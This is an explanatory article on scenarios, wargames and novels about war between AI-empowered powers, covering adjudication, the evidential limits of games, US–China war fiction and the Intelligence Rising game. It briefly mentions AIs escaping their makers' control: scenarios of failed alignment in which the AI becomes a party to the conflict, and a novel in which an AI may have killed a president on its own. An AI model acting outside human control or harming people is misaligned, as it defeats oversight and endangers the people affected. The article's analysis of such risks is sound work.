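# Scenarios and Wargames of War Between AI-Empowered Powers

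## What a scenario, a wargame and a role-play can and cannot show

Scenarios and wargames of war between AI-empowered powers are stories and games about how states or companies strengthened by artificial intelligence (AI) might come to fight one another. Most set the United States against China. Novelists, AI researchers, think tanks and defence ministries write them. Some are thrillers, and others are tabletop exercises for small groups of officials.

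No two great powers have fought with advanced AI on both sides, so analysts have no record to study. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, note that there is little or no data on how new technologies, including AI, affect war, and that policymakers often fill such gaps with inferences from games. Military gamers debated how far these inferences hold long before anyone applied them to AI.

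### The genres

A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, written to explore how events might connect. Its author need not think it likely. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that events can confirm or refute. Giving a 5 percent chance to a blockade of Taiwan in a named year is a forecast, while describing that blockade week by week is a scenario. The two often mix. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of an AI race published in April 2025, is a scenario with dates, so readers may judge it as a forecast.

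A war novel is a scenario with characters and a plot, written mainly to entertain. Its author may also want to warn a government about a weakness, but no rule stops the author from letting a risky plan succeed for the sake of drama.

A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion in which players take roles and decide how to respond to an unfolding crisis. Emergency planners use them often, and *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US disaster agency FEMA, lists testing plans, rehearsing ideas and finding weak points among the purposes. In a wargame, opposing players make moves, and rules or umpires decide the results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) puts the players' decisions at the centre, since they must change what happens next. According to *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022), a wargame needs human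 players, an immersive scenario, rules, and consequences that matter to the players. That would exclude recent experiments in which language models play the governments, though the researchers who run them also call them wargames.

Britain's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, in *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework*, places facilitated discussions, tabletop exercises and full adversarial wargames on one spectrum. Role-play, in which a player speaks and decides as a particular leader or institution, can appear anywhere along it. Wargamers still distinguish a wargame from a mere discussion, which they disparagingly call a BOGSAT (a bunch of guys sitting around a table). Robert Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, argues in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that an event is not a wargame if its only data are what the participants said, and that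 its findings deserve less weight.

The word "scenario" causes confusion because gamers use it for the background story that leads to the opening crisis, while futurists use it for the whole story, including the ending. "Starting crisis" is the clearer name for what the players receive.

### The AI and strategy terms

Most of these works rest on a chain of ideas about how AI could turn into power. Compute is the processing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so theft of weights is common in these stories. Data centres are common targets because they are large and hard to hide.

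Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work, though authors set the threshold differently. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In an intelligence explosion, the proposed route from AGI to superintelligence, AI systems take over AI research and build better systems that do the research faster still, so progress accelerates sharply. Sceptics reply that research also needs experiments, which require chips that even very capable AI could not produce overnight. How fast a scenario moves, and so how long its governments have to think, depends largely on which view it adopts.

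If an intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of a few months could grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate all rivals. That prospect makes deterrence harder, because deterrence works when a state holds back from attacking because it expects to lose more than it would gain. A state that fears a rival will soon be able to disarm it may decide that waiting is more dangerous than acting. The leading state could promise to be gentle later, but that may not help because nobody could enforce the promise. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem.

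War can also start without anyone choosing it. Inadvertent escalation happens when one side widens a conflict without meaning to. Suppose a navy protects its ships by jamming a satellite that also carries the enemy's warning system for nuclear attack. The enemy may mistake the jamming for the start of a nuclear strike.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In scenarios that assume alignment fails, the AI itself becomes a party to the conflict, and the winner of the AI race may not control its own AI.

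### How an exercise runs

A sponsor starts with a question, and a designer turns it into a starting crisis with roles, rules and a timetable. The players read a briefing and split into groups called cells, each representing a government, a company or an armed force. Blue usually means one's own side and Red the opponent. Other colours vary in meaning. The UK Ministry of Defence uses white for diplomats and international organisations, while Goldblum and Reddie use it for the team that runs the game.

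Play then moves in turns. Each cell discusses its position, may negotiate with other cells, and gives its decisions to the control team, which works out the results and describes the new situation. A turn can represent minutes or years. The length matters in games about AI because a missile exchange unfolds in hours, while a race to build better models takes months or longer.

Between or during turns, the control team gives players new information, called injects, such as a news report, a leaked memo or a cyberattack of unknown origin. According to FEMA, the simplest exercises keep the starting situation constant while the group works through a list of problems, and advanced ones use prepared messages to change the situation during play. The NATO *Wargaming Handbook*, a beginners' guide with a disclaimer of official status, adds other ways to put players under pressure, including scarce resources,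 conflicting information and rival private goals.

Deciding results, or adjudication, is where most of the hidden choices sit. Take an invented move in which Red orders a covert cyberattack on a Blue data centre. The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes four ways to settle it:

- Under free adjudication, an umpire with relevant experience judges what happened.
- Under rigid adjudication, the rules fix the answer in advance; a table might give the attack a 40 percent chance, and someone rolls dice.
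- Under semi-rigid adjudication, the umpire consults the table and may overrule it.
- Under consensual adjudication, players and umpires agree on an outcome.

In a variant called the matrix game, Red gives several specific reasons why the attack would work, Blue can answer them, and an umpire rules after a short debate. Rules of this kind suit subjects without good data, such as AI sabotage, but the result depends on who argues best. At the end the group reviews what happened and why, and the organisers write up the lessons.

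### What the outcome of a game is evidence of

The designer shapes a game's results before the first move by choosing the opening scenario and the players' options. A game that opens with a Chinese theft of American model weights can reveal something about responses to theft but not how likely theft is. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, doubts that insights gained on one "road to war" carry over to another. If the rules offer sanctions, sabotage and missile strikes but no way to negotiate inspections, no run will end in an inspection treaty.

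Umpires can also steer a game's outcome. Rubel describes control teams that pick the situation they need for the next turn, then work backwards to the battle results that would produce it. His clearest example is a Naval War College game of 2000, set on the brink of war, in which Blue had to act quickly to avoid catastrophic casualties. A small group of experts played the national leadership and, under pressure from the game's directors, made fast, aggressive decisions. Blue's commanders struck first and won decisively, and the report on the game praised the speed that computer networks had given them. Rubel, who watched, thought the leadership had been played so unrealistically that the report's conclusion about speed was worthless.

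Players take risks in games that they would avoid with real lives at stake, and Rubel adds that this is partly because the game ends on schedule, so nobody has to live with what follows the last move. This tilts results towards war. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues answer, in part, that experienced officials resemble real decision-makers more closely than the usual survey respondents do, and that players face the results of their own choices. Tecott accepts the comparison but still sees a large gap between a player in a conference room and a leader who faces the loss of cities. She seems right, since a game can be more realistic than a survey without being close to a real crisis. In games about superintelligence, players must also imagine a position that no official has ever held.

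Most games run only once, which makes these problems worse. Goldblum and Reddie conclude that a single run shows one possible future and gives no reason to think it the most likely. Even a few runs prove little. If an AI crisis game led to war half the time, three runs would still all end in war one time in eight.

Repeating a wargame reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a flaw shared by every run. Ten sessions with the same briefing, rules and umpire rest on the same assumptions, so they are not ten independent samples of possible futures. Agreement between different games can also mislead. Rubel describes a military organisation that gave a finding more weight each time it recurred, although the same senior experts went from game to game and made the same remarks. He also imagines two games in which a certain type of ship keeps sinking. In one, umpires tested the ship's defences,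 but in the other they sank ships on purpose to see how headquarters handled bad news. Guidance on wargaming has a milder version of this problem. NATO lists four limits of wargames that match the British ones, but a footnote credits the British handbook.

One remedy is to treat the game as an experiment. Goldblum, Reddie and their colleagues worked on SIGNAL, a nuclear crisis game in which researchers change the capability cards that players hold at the start. Comparing games with and without a weapon isolates the weapon's effect on players' choices, and the team found some support for the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. This method requires a simpler game world. An AI version could test whether players strike sooner when a rival's progress is hidden from them, but it could not establish that an intelligence explosion is coming.

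Whether games can predict anything is disputed. The UK Ministry of Defence holds in its handbook that they can show an outcome to be plausible but never probable, yet it also cites work by K. C. Green that found role-play better than a single expert at forecasting decisions in conflicts. Tecott asks why a well-designed game, played many times, should not change one's estimate of how a cause affects behaviour. It should change that estimate a little, but it supports only a conditional claim, such as "players with this option escalate more often than players without it". A game played only once does not support even a claim of that kind.

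Games have a better record at finding flaws in plans. In 1905 Major General J. M. Grierson ran a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had allowed 42 ships and seven days to carry the British Army across the Channel, but in the game only 22 ships were running by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. The UK Ministry of Defence, which tells the story to promote wargaming, credits the game with too much, including the Entente Cordiale, which was signed the year before, but the shipping problem was real. In the Second World War, Royal Navy gamers worked out that German submarines were attacking from inside the convoys, and events proved them right. That result was valuable because it could be checked at sea, whereas there are no real events yet against which to check a game about superintelligence.

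Admiral Nimitz told the Naval War College in 1950 that nothing in the war with Japan had surprised him except the kamikaze tactics. He explained that people had played that war in "so many different ways". That preparation came from the whole set of games, since any one of them would have been wrong about most things as a forecast.

### A ten-step story

The same arithmetic applies to written scenarios. Imagine a scenario with ten steps, in which a company automates its AI research, a rival government steals the weights, the first government finds out, and so on to a missile strike on a data centre. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance, given that everything before it has happened. Although each step is likely, the chance that the whole story comes true as told is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. Here is how the result changes with the odds of each step and the number of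 steps.

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, but readers tend to feel that it does, because each detail makes the story more vivid and easier to believe. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

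Critics of scenarios can misuse this multiplication, though. It works only if the probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If an author rates each step at 80 percent on its own, multiplying is wrong whenever the steps share a cause. If one breakthrough drives all ten steps, the probability of the whole scenario could be as high as 80 percent.

The 11 percent is the chance that events follow the whole story, which is only one way to reach a strike on a data centre. If a quarter of the futures that depart from the story also end in a strike, the total chance of one is 11 percent plus a quarter of the remaining 89, or about 33 percent. The story's improbability is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the danger.

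An 11 percent chance can be high for a single story. If each of the ten steps had two possible outcomes, with 80–20 odds, there would be 1,024 possible stories. The story told, in which the likelier outcome happens at every step, would probably not happen, but it would be at least four times as likely as any other.

A scenario can be useful even if it is unlikely to come true. Writing the steps in order forces an author to decide what the rival does after the theft and who in government hears of it first, which a general warning about "AI risk" leaves open. A reader who rejects the ending can point to the step where the scenario goes wrong. Readers can also check the early steps against events. At 80 percent a step, the story above would match reality for between three and four steps on average before diverging. A reader who had seen the first three come true should raise the probability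 of the whole story from 11 percent to 21, so the ending would still be unlikely.

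## Novels of war between the United States and China, 2015–2026

The longest step-by-step stories of a war between the United States and China are novels, and most of their authors have served in or advised armed forces. The best known are *Ghost Fleet* (2015), *2034* (2021) and *White Sun War* (2023). *2054* (2024), the sequel to *2034*, moves from war between the two countries to a wider race for AI.

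Much of the advanced technology in these books is not AI. Malicious code, radio jamming, cut cables and microchips altered at the factory do not require machine learning. Drones that choose their own course or target do depend on AI, as does software that works out for a commander what the enemy is doing.

### *Ghost Fleet*

P. W. Singer, a defence analyst, and August Cole, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter, started work on *Ghost Fleet* in about 2012. Singer recalls in New America's *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (2025) that most American security experts then expected a future of counterterrorism and believed that Washington could coax China into partnership.

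In the novel, unrest has brought down the Chinese Communist Party, and a council of businessmen and officers called the Directorate governs China. A gas field in the Mariana Trench gives the country secure energy and makes it less vulnerable to sanctions. China and Russia have also learned to track nuclear-powered ships and submarines by the radiation from their reactors.

At the start of the war, a virus planted in the US Defense Intelligence Agency prepares the way for a huge cyberattack. Infected microchips cripple the F-35 fighter, and anti-satellite weapons knock out GPS and much of the US military's communications. Russian fighters and drones raid the American base on Okinawa. China then destroys most of the US Pacific Fleet and occupies Hawaii.

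The Americans recover partly by returning to older technology. The navy brings its mothballed ships, the "ghost fleet" of the title, back into service, and the government recycles old microchips that China had no chance to infect. Insurgents on Oahu copy the tactics that American troops once faced in Iraq and Afghanistan. A billionaire's private soldiers seize the Chinese space station, and the hacker group Anonymous cripples the Directorate's cyber forces. American forces retake Hawaii, and the war ends with both sides roughly where they started.

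AI plays a minor role in the novel. Liptak's *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* describes autonomous drones and warships fighting from the Pacific up to low Earth orbit, but compromised hardware, hacking and missiles decide the opening of the war. The plot also depends on nuclear restraint that the technology does not explain. Tracking American submarines weakens the US nuclear deterrent, but the United States would still have its land-based missiles and bombers while a foreign army held one of its states.

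At least one politician mistook part of *Ghost Fleet* for a forecast. In a 2017 speech, Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's opposition leader, warned that his country might fall apart by 2030, citing background from the novel as if it came from an academic study.

### *2034* and its critics

Elliot Ackerman, a novelist and former US Marine, wrote *2034* with James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO supreme commander. As the novel opens, American warships patrolling the South China Sea find a burning Chinese trawler with advanced communications equipment on board and seize the vessel. Meanwhile, someone remotely hacks an F-35 and lands it in Iran, which holds the pilot. A Chinese defence attaché offers a swap, but the talks fail.

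The next steps, as Kathryn Urban summarises them in American University's *Book Review of 2034* and Benjamin Woodson in Woodson's *Book Review* (2021), are these:

- China shuts down the White House's systems, cuts off the American fleet's communications and destroys the ships. Its navy then surrounds Taiwan.
- Russia cuts undersea cables, and the United States loses its internet connections.
- The American president orders a nuclear strike on Zhanjiang, a Chinese naval base and city. China destroys San Diego and Galveston.
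- The president sends aircraft to destroy three more Chinese cities. India steps in by force to stop the war, but one attack gets through and destroys Shanghai, killing tens of millions.

*2034* ends with India as the leading power. In the novel, cyberattacks cause the jet hijacking and the blackouts, cutting a cable is ordinary sabotage, and the American commanders respond by steering and firing by hand. None of these steps needs AI. *Ghost Fleet* and *2034* both show American networks failing at the start of a war, but their agreement is weak evidence that this would happen, because both come from the same small circle of American defence writers.

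Woodson calls the hacking "cyber magic" because it drives the plot without any explanation of how it works. He argues that any American government since the 1960s would have taken the loss of contact with its nuclear forces for a first strike and retaliated massively. The novel does skip this danger, a classic route to inadvertent escalation, but Woodson is too sure of the result, since no president has ever faced such a blackout. His objection to the trawler is stronger. Soviet pilots more than once defected to the West in advanced aircraft, and those disputes ended without shooting, so it is hard to see why a dispute over a fishing boat full of electronics would lead to the loss of an American fleet.

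Urban also finds it far-fetched that Chinese hackers could slip into American military networks at will, and places China's comparative advantage in influence operations and the theft of intellectual property. She thinks Beijing is unlikely to provoke a war to settle its claims in the South China Sea. In her view, the authors misread the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad, as a way to force other states into military cooperation, when its purpose is mainly commercial.

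Another *Book Review* calls the ending the least realistic part, because the nuclear exchange simply stops after Shanghai. The reviewer also regrets that no doctor, journalist or other civilian speaks for the ruined cities, which makes their destruction feel like a move in a wargame.

Ackerman and Stavridis have answered some of this criticism. In Carnegie Council's *2054, with Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis* (2024), Stavridis rejects the comparison with Tom Clancy, whose thrillers end with the good guys winning. He says *2034* has no good or bad guys, and its villain is war. That fairly describes the characters. Urban credits the book with making American readers look at naval patrols from Beijing's side, and Stavridis says the fate of the Chinese admiral still moves him. But Woodson, who thinks the book paints China as a "Bond villain", objects to the plot, in which Beijing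 sets the trap that starts the war.

Their broader defence is that the books are cautionary and not predictive. Stavridis wants readers to "reverse engineer" the catastrophe and avoid it, as he thinks Cold War novels helped people to do. This does not answer the objections, because readers can only reverse engineer a plausible chain of events. If the war in a novel depends on hacking that could not happen, preventing that hacking would not prevent a real war. In Publishers Weekly's *Very Dark Scenarios*, Stavridis separates the "strategic arc", which he believes has held up well, from the details, some of which he expects to be wrong. The novel's one-term Pence presidency is one detail that was wrong. Tension between the United States and China has lasted, but many stories with different endings would share that arc.

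### AI as a weapon and as the prize

AI does more of the fighting in *White Sun War*, by the retired Australian major general Mick Ryan. He had already set out his ideas about future warfare in a non-fiction book, *War Transformed* (2022), which Grondelski (2023) reviewed together with the novel. According to *What Would a Future War with China Look Like?*, Ryan chose fiction partly because he could describe operations and units without disclosing classified plans.

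The book is written as a history of a war that China starts in 2028 to take Taiwan. China fights a coalition that includes the United States and Japan. Ryan focuses on the fighting, which wargames of a Taiwan war also explore, and leaves out the kind of diplomatic puzzle that opens *2034*. His characters include an American cavalry officer, a Space Force sergeant, a Chinese marine commander, a Taiwanese private and China's president.

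A reviewer for Air University, the US Air Force's centre for officer education, singles out a scene in which AI helps an officer named Lee understand how the enemy is attacking and keep friendly units from hitting one another. Then enemy and friendly vehicles, people and machines become mixed up, and the technology cannot tell them apart. As the campaign goes on, both sides rely more on robotic and autonomous weapons and put fewer humans at the front.

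Reviewers disagree about what decides the war in Mick Ryan's novel *White Sun War*. *Mick Ryan, White Sun War*, a review from the Modern War Institute at West Point, stresses leadership, preparation and ideas from the lower ranks, and links them to Ukraine's resistance to Russia. Kerg, in *Book Review*, thinks the human side is well drawn but overshadowed by Ryan's expertise in technology. In both readings, AI speeds up a war that governments chose for reasons that predate the technology.

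In *2054*, by contrast, the powers compete for AI itself. President Ángel Castro collapses during a speech and dies, and the evidence points to a weapon, produced by a breakthrough in AI, that edits a victim's genes from a distance. Americans disagree over whether he was murdered, and the country drifts towards civil war between two factions, the Dreamers and the Truthers. Investigators look in the Amazon for Ray Kurzweil, the real-life inventor who predicted the "Singularity", which in the novel means the merging of human and machine minds. Japan, Brazil and Nigeria have become major players in the race to reach it.

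Ackerman told the Carnegie Council that whoever wins that race will have a vast advantage, so the contest is zero-sum and belongs to great-power politics. His premise is the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but his conclusion does not follow from it, since a large advantage for the winner need not be an equal loss for everyone else. In the same conversation Stavridis compared AI with the printing press and electricity, which spread far beyond the countries that had them first.

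The Kirkus Reviews reviewer found the danger in *2054* unconvincing, the stakes "mushier" than in *2034* and the ending anticlimactic. Warwick, a book blogger, complained that the novel never makes clear whether a person or an AI killed the president. This ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to learn from the book, because a government would respond very differently to an assassin using AI than to an AI acting on its own.

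The trilogy, which began with the United States and China destroying each other's cities, closed in May 2026 with *2084*, a novel about a war over climate change. According to Publishers Weekly's *2084* (2026), the two countries are now allies, facing both an alliance of India and Japan and a bloc of nations that demand payment for the damage to their climate.

### Useful fiction and its customers

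Singer and Cole have turned what they did in *Ghost Fleet* into a method they call useful fiction, or FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence". IFLScience's *UK Government Employs Science Fiction Writers* traces the term FICINT to Cole in 2015. Cole and Singer set out the method's rules in *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*. The story must happen in the real world, people must behave as real people would, and plans must go wrong. Every technology must exist or be in development, with no "vaporware". The story should be set in the near future, because prediction beyond a generation or two turns into magic. The writer researches it like a non-fiction book and shows the sources, as *Ghost Fleet* does with more than 400 endnotes.

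By these rules, Ackerman and Stavridis write a different kind of fiction. Stavridis likes fiction because it frees him from the "straitjacket" of footnotes, and *2084* is set well past the time limit. The rule against vaporware helps explain why *Ghost Fleet* has autonomous drones but no superintelligence. An author who applied it today would have to decide whether a company's declared aim of building superintelligence counts as developing it.

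An endnote can show that a compromised chip or an anti-satellite missile exists, but not that dozens of such attacks would all succeed on the same morning against an enemy who is also trying to win. This is the conjunction problem again, and carefully sourcing each part can make it harder to notice.

Armed forces have bought such stories. August Cole wrote *Automated Valor* for the British Army. It opens with a 24-year-old driving an infantry fighting vehicle under attack about twenty years in the future. The US Army commissioned graphic novellas about cyber and electronic warfare. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, set up to rethink American cybersecurity, opened its report with a short story about a congressional aide after a wave of cyberattacks on Washington. Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl, ordered stories from both Cole and P. W. Singer. The latest entry in Singer's list of such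 work, in *Useful Fiction*, is *Operation LOCK-IN*, for US Special Operations Command, in June 2026.

The genre can also describe a defeat without a war. Cole and Singer praise *The War That Never Was?* (2020), by a retired American admiral and a former head of the CIA, which describes China achieving a fait accompli over Taiwan before serious fighting starts. Novelists have little reason to choose that outcome, so novels are a poor guide to how often crises end that way.

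Evidence of the stories' effects is weaker than evidence of their sales. Cole and Singer say that they have briefed more than 75 military and government organisations on *Ghost Fleet*, and that an admiral who read it set off an inquiry that led to the repair of a real weakness. They also credit the book with the name of a $3.6 billion programme of unmanned ships, but this is weak evidence because sailors already called the reserve fleet the ghost fleet. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* reports these effects as Cole and Singer's claims. The two have a commercial interest in them, since their company, Useful Fiction, sells the method to the Pentagon, NATO and large corporations. They are also the source of the story that Chinese intelligence agents came to book signings, which even if true would show curiosity about them rather than belief in the plot.

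### France's Red Team Défense

In 2019 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces created Red Team Défense, a standing group of about ten science-fiction authors and screenwriters. They imagine conflicts that could take place between 2030 and 2060, according to the ministry's *La Red Team Défense dévoile ses nouveaux scénarios de menaces* (2022). The Paris university PSL runs the programme for the ministry, and scientists and officers advise the writers.

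In *La Red Team Défense*, Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas (2022), who come from the programme, the university and the ministry's innovation agency, explain why the programme is needed. The armed forces must prepare for the future, but engineering and military planning move slowly and predictions are often wrong. One example came from a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The next French aircraft carrier would not enter the water until about 2030, so the navy had to imagine the world in which it would serve.

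The group presented its first work in December 2020 and went through four seasons. The early scenarios include *Barbary Pirates 3.0* and *Chronicle of a Cultural Death Foretold*, and a book of them appeared in 2022. The ministry unveiled the last two in June 2023 at an evening event at the Banque de France.

The French brief is nearly the opposite of Singer and Cole's. Emmanuel Chiva, then head of the innovation agency, said in a press document from Université PSL (2022) that he expected the writers to invent societies nobody had thought of, armies that would surprise the ministry and weapons that do not yet exist. Singer and Cole's rules keep a story credible to officers but tie it to what laboratories are already working on. Chiva's brief leaves more room for surprise but makes it harder to tell a warning from a fantasy. *The French army's Red Team program* examines a related tension between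 a genre that thrives on paradox and an army that wants practical results. Because the ministry keeps part of the work confidential, outsiders cannot check whether any scenario has changed a plan or a purchase.

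## Intelligence Rising and role-playing the AI race, 2018–2024

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the AI race. Small teams act as the US and Chinese governments and large AI companies, and play through ten years or more of fast AI progress in about four hours. Players decide whether a power that is losing the race gives up or attacks, and dice determine whether their choice works. The designers made the game mainly for teaching and class it as a tabletop exercise, though its opposing moves and umpire bring it close to a wargame.

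### From free play to fixed rules

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. From 2018 Avin worked with James Fox, a computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who studies AI forecasting, to develop the idea into a repeatable exercise.

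The first games had almost no rules. Players chose their own roles, from presidents and generals to company heads and campaigners, and could try anything they had time for. A facilitator decided the outcome. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) report more than 30 events, with three to 70 participants each. A game usually had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. The facilitators wanted players to be realistic without being timid, so they suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10 percent likely.

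In one game in Cambridge, three players took the roles of the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The scenario ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 percent and most people content on a universal basic income. AGI existed, and confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent.

Such endings were hard to compare because every game had different actors. In late summer 2019 the team spent five days in Oxford writing a structured version with eight roles: the president and defence minister of each country, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Tencent and at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Earlier trials had suggested that actors with neither advanced AI research nor the power to regulate it made little difference. An online version followed in April 2020.

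### How a game works

The introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list four resources for each team. Hard power is used for military action, soft power for persuasion, recruitment and law-making, and cyber power for hacking and defending against it. The fourth, a budget, can buy more of the other three. Each team also holds units of "AI talent", which originally meant researchers and later included data and compute.

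Teams spend talent on a technology tree, a chart in which each advance unlocks others. One branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Early advances bring immediate benefits. For example, a general language model gives a team more talent, and automated propaganda gives it more soft power. The top level holds two forms of radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in this game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, a large set of specialised systems that together could do as much as AGI.

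A round lasts about half an hour and stands for two years:

1. Teams negotiate with one another.
2. Each team picks two actions, at least one of them public, and must assign all its talent to research or products. No team knows what the others have picked.
3. The facilitator resolves everything at once with six-sided dice, on which a five or a six is a success, and describes the new state of the world.

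A single die therefore succeeds one time in three. Each unit of talent on a research project adds a die, so three units have about a 70 percent chance of completing a project that needs one success. New products also cause "concerns", such as misinformation, which lower a global stability score unless someone deals with them. An American presidential election takes place every second round, and the facilitator decides it with dice, taking into account the state of the economy or civil unrest.

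A team wins by safely developing one of the two top-level systems, or by keeping one of its four resources three points above the next highest for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops a top-level system without enough safety work. The game has no separate rules for war, so a team that wants to bomb a rival's data centre spends hard power on it as one of its two actions, and the facilitator works out the damage and the effect on stability.

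### How the facilitators drew their lessons

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the three facilitators learned from 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin ran 20 of them, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. Seven games were for university courses, seven for think tanks or charities, four for AI companies and two for insurers. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members often worry about AI risk. At least 39 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Twenty-one of the groups were in Britain and seven in the United States, and none is listed as being in China.

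The study addresses three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed the facilitators' views. Alexander Saeri, an elicitation expert who had not run any of the games, led the process. He gave each of the three facilitators the notes from that person's own games, and each wrote a separate list of answers. Together they then grouped the answers on a shared online board and named the groups. This produced five main lessons for decision-makers, twelve clusters of recurring events and eight topics on which the facilitators' thinking had changed.

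Writing the lists separately kept the facilitators from simply echoing one another on the day. But they had swapped notes between games for four years, and the study acknowledges that their three sets of reflections are not independent. Saeri was an outsider to the games, but he is one of the study's four authors.

The results rely largely on memory, because facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and wrote a report to the client for about a quarter. The form included a ranking of how prominent eleven themes were, including military actions or threats. The study does not publish a tally from those 17 forms, though even that would have been more useful than a general impression.

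The study also has no control group. The team could have compared games with and without the "policy tree" it introduced in 2023, which was based on research into how to govern advanced AI. But the study leaves out every game that used the tree, so readers cannot tell whether players raced less when they had better policies available.

### Racing

When companies in the game published their research, they almost always ended up racing each other. They poached each other's researchers and put most of their talent into capabilities. Company teams spent much of their time persuading both governments, including the rival one, that AI safety mattered, but left their own safety work until the end. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones did. Governments reacted to earlier problems, and some were still working on misinformation when companies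 were close to automating most jobs.

No team delayed deploying a top-level system over an imminent safety concern, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players worried about AI safety in real life.

The rules explain part of this. Developing a top-level system safely wins the game, while waiting wins nothing and may let a rival win. Teams must assign all their talent every round, so they cannot simply slow down, although they can move talent to safety research. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the game is implicitly zero-sum. They also designed it so that companies get ahead of governments unless governments act early, and made AI progress faster than they expected at the time. The finding that governments lag behind therefore largely repeats an assumption. The facilitators remark that real progress later came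 surprisingly close to the game's pace, which makes that pace less of a distortion but does not show how real governments would respond to it.

The victory conditions cannot be the whole explanation, though. The designers formally added them only for the online version, and Avin and colleagues had already seen players in almost all of the earlier structured games put as many resources as they could into ever more advanced technology, even when previous advances had proved dangerous. Those earlier games already had scarce talent, which the designers had added to create competition. A fair test would have the same players also play a version that rewards a shared good ending, and compare the results.

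### Cooperation and good endings

Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate. The best chance came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several rounds and then signed a treaty with strong verification. Pausing development before reaching the top level also often prevented a catastrophe, although the facilitators say such caution may be less realistic. This is consistent with the finding that nobody delayed deployment, because it is easier for a team to agree to a pause before a system exists than to give up a finished one.

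Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the final system jointly, and teams often broke the agreements they made. After the parties signed, the facilitator secretly asked each one whether it would comply, and made cheating harder the more effort had gone into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. Even if nobody did, the ending typically depended on a dice roll that decided whether the system was safe.

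The game's safety rules reward coordination. If several teams reach a top-level system in the last round, each rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system is enough to prevent a good ending. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 80 percent with one system, 64 percent with two and 51 percent with three. Real systems might share the same flaw, and so fail or succeed together, which would make a second developer less dangerous than in the game. Rivals may well need to cooperate, but players would draw that lesson from the game even if extra developers added less danger.

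The study also finds that nationalising AI companies is the most effective way to solve the coordination problem, and that China does it more easily. When an American government team tried to nationalise a company, the facilitators required extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. That may be realistic, but it means the difference between the two countries reflects the facilitators' judgement more than the results of play.

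Players acting as China's government also tended to take safety seriously and to behave more predictably than the American team. Over the years the facilitators, who describe themselves as committed to Western values, came to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. The games are limited evidence for such a large conclusion, because the people playing Chinese leaders were mostly Europeans and Americans. According to the study, many players felt less comfortable in Chinese roles, and even confident players may portray a role inaccurately.

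### How often the games ended in war

The study gives no count of games that ended in armed conflict. It describes frequencies only in loose terms:

| Event | Frequency given in the study |
|---|---|
| The team or bloc in second place attacks to stop the leader | "quite a few games" |
| Chinese forces seize the factories of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker | "around a third of the most recent games" |
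| Someone uses nuclear weapons | "a few games" |
| Rivals agree to slow down or to develop the final system jointly | "the few games" |
| A team delays deployment because of safety | none |

These phrases are not enough to calculate a rate of war, because the "attack" in the first row may be a cyber operation with no shots fired, and the study does not give the number of games that count as the most recent.

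It is clearer how the games reached conflict than how often they did. Hard power seldom mattered before the last rounds, except around Taiwan. Spying came earlier, and the theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research late in the game while the other led in cyber capabilities. If the second bloc stole the first's work in the final round, the race was suddenly level. Some games then moved to negotiations and others to attacks, or several teams deployed their AI systems at the same time.

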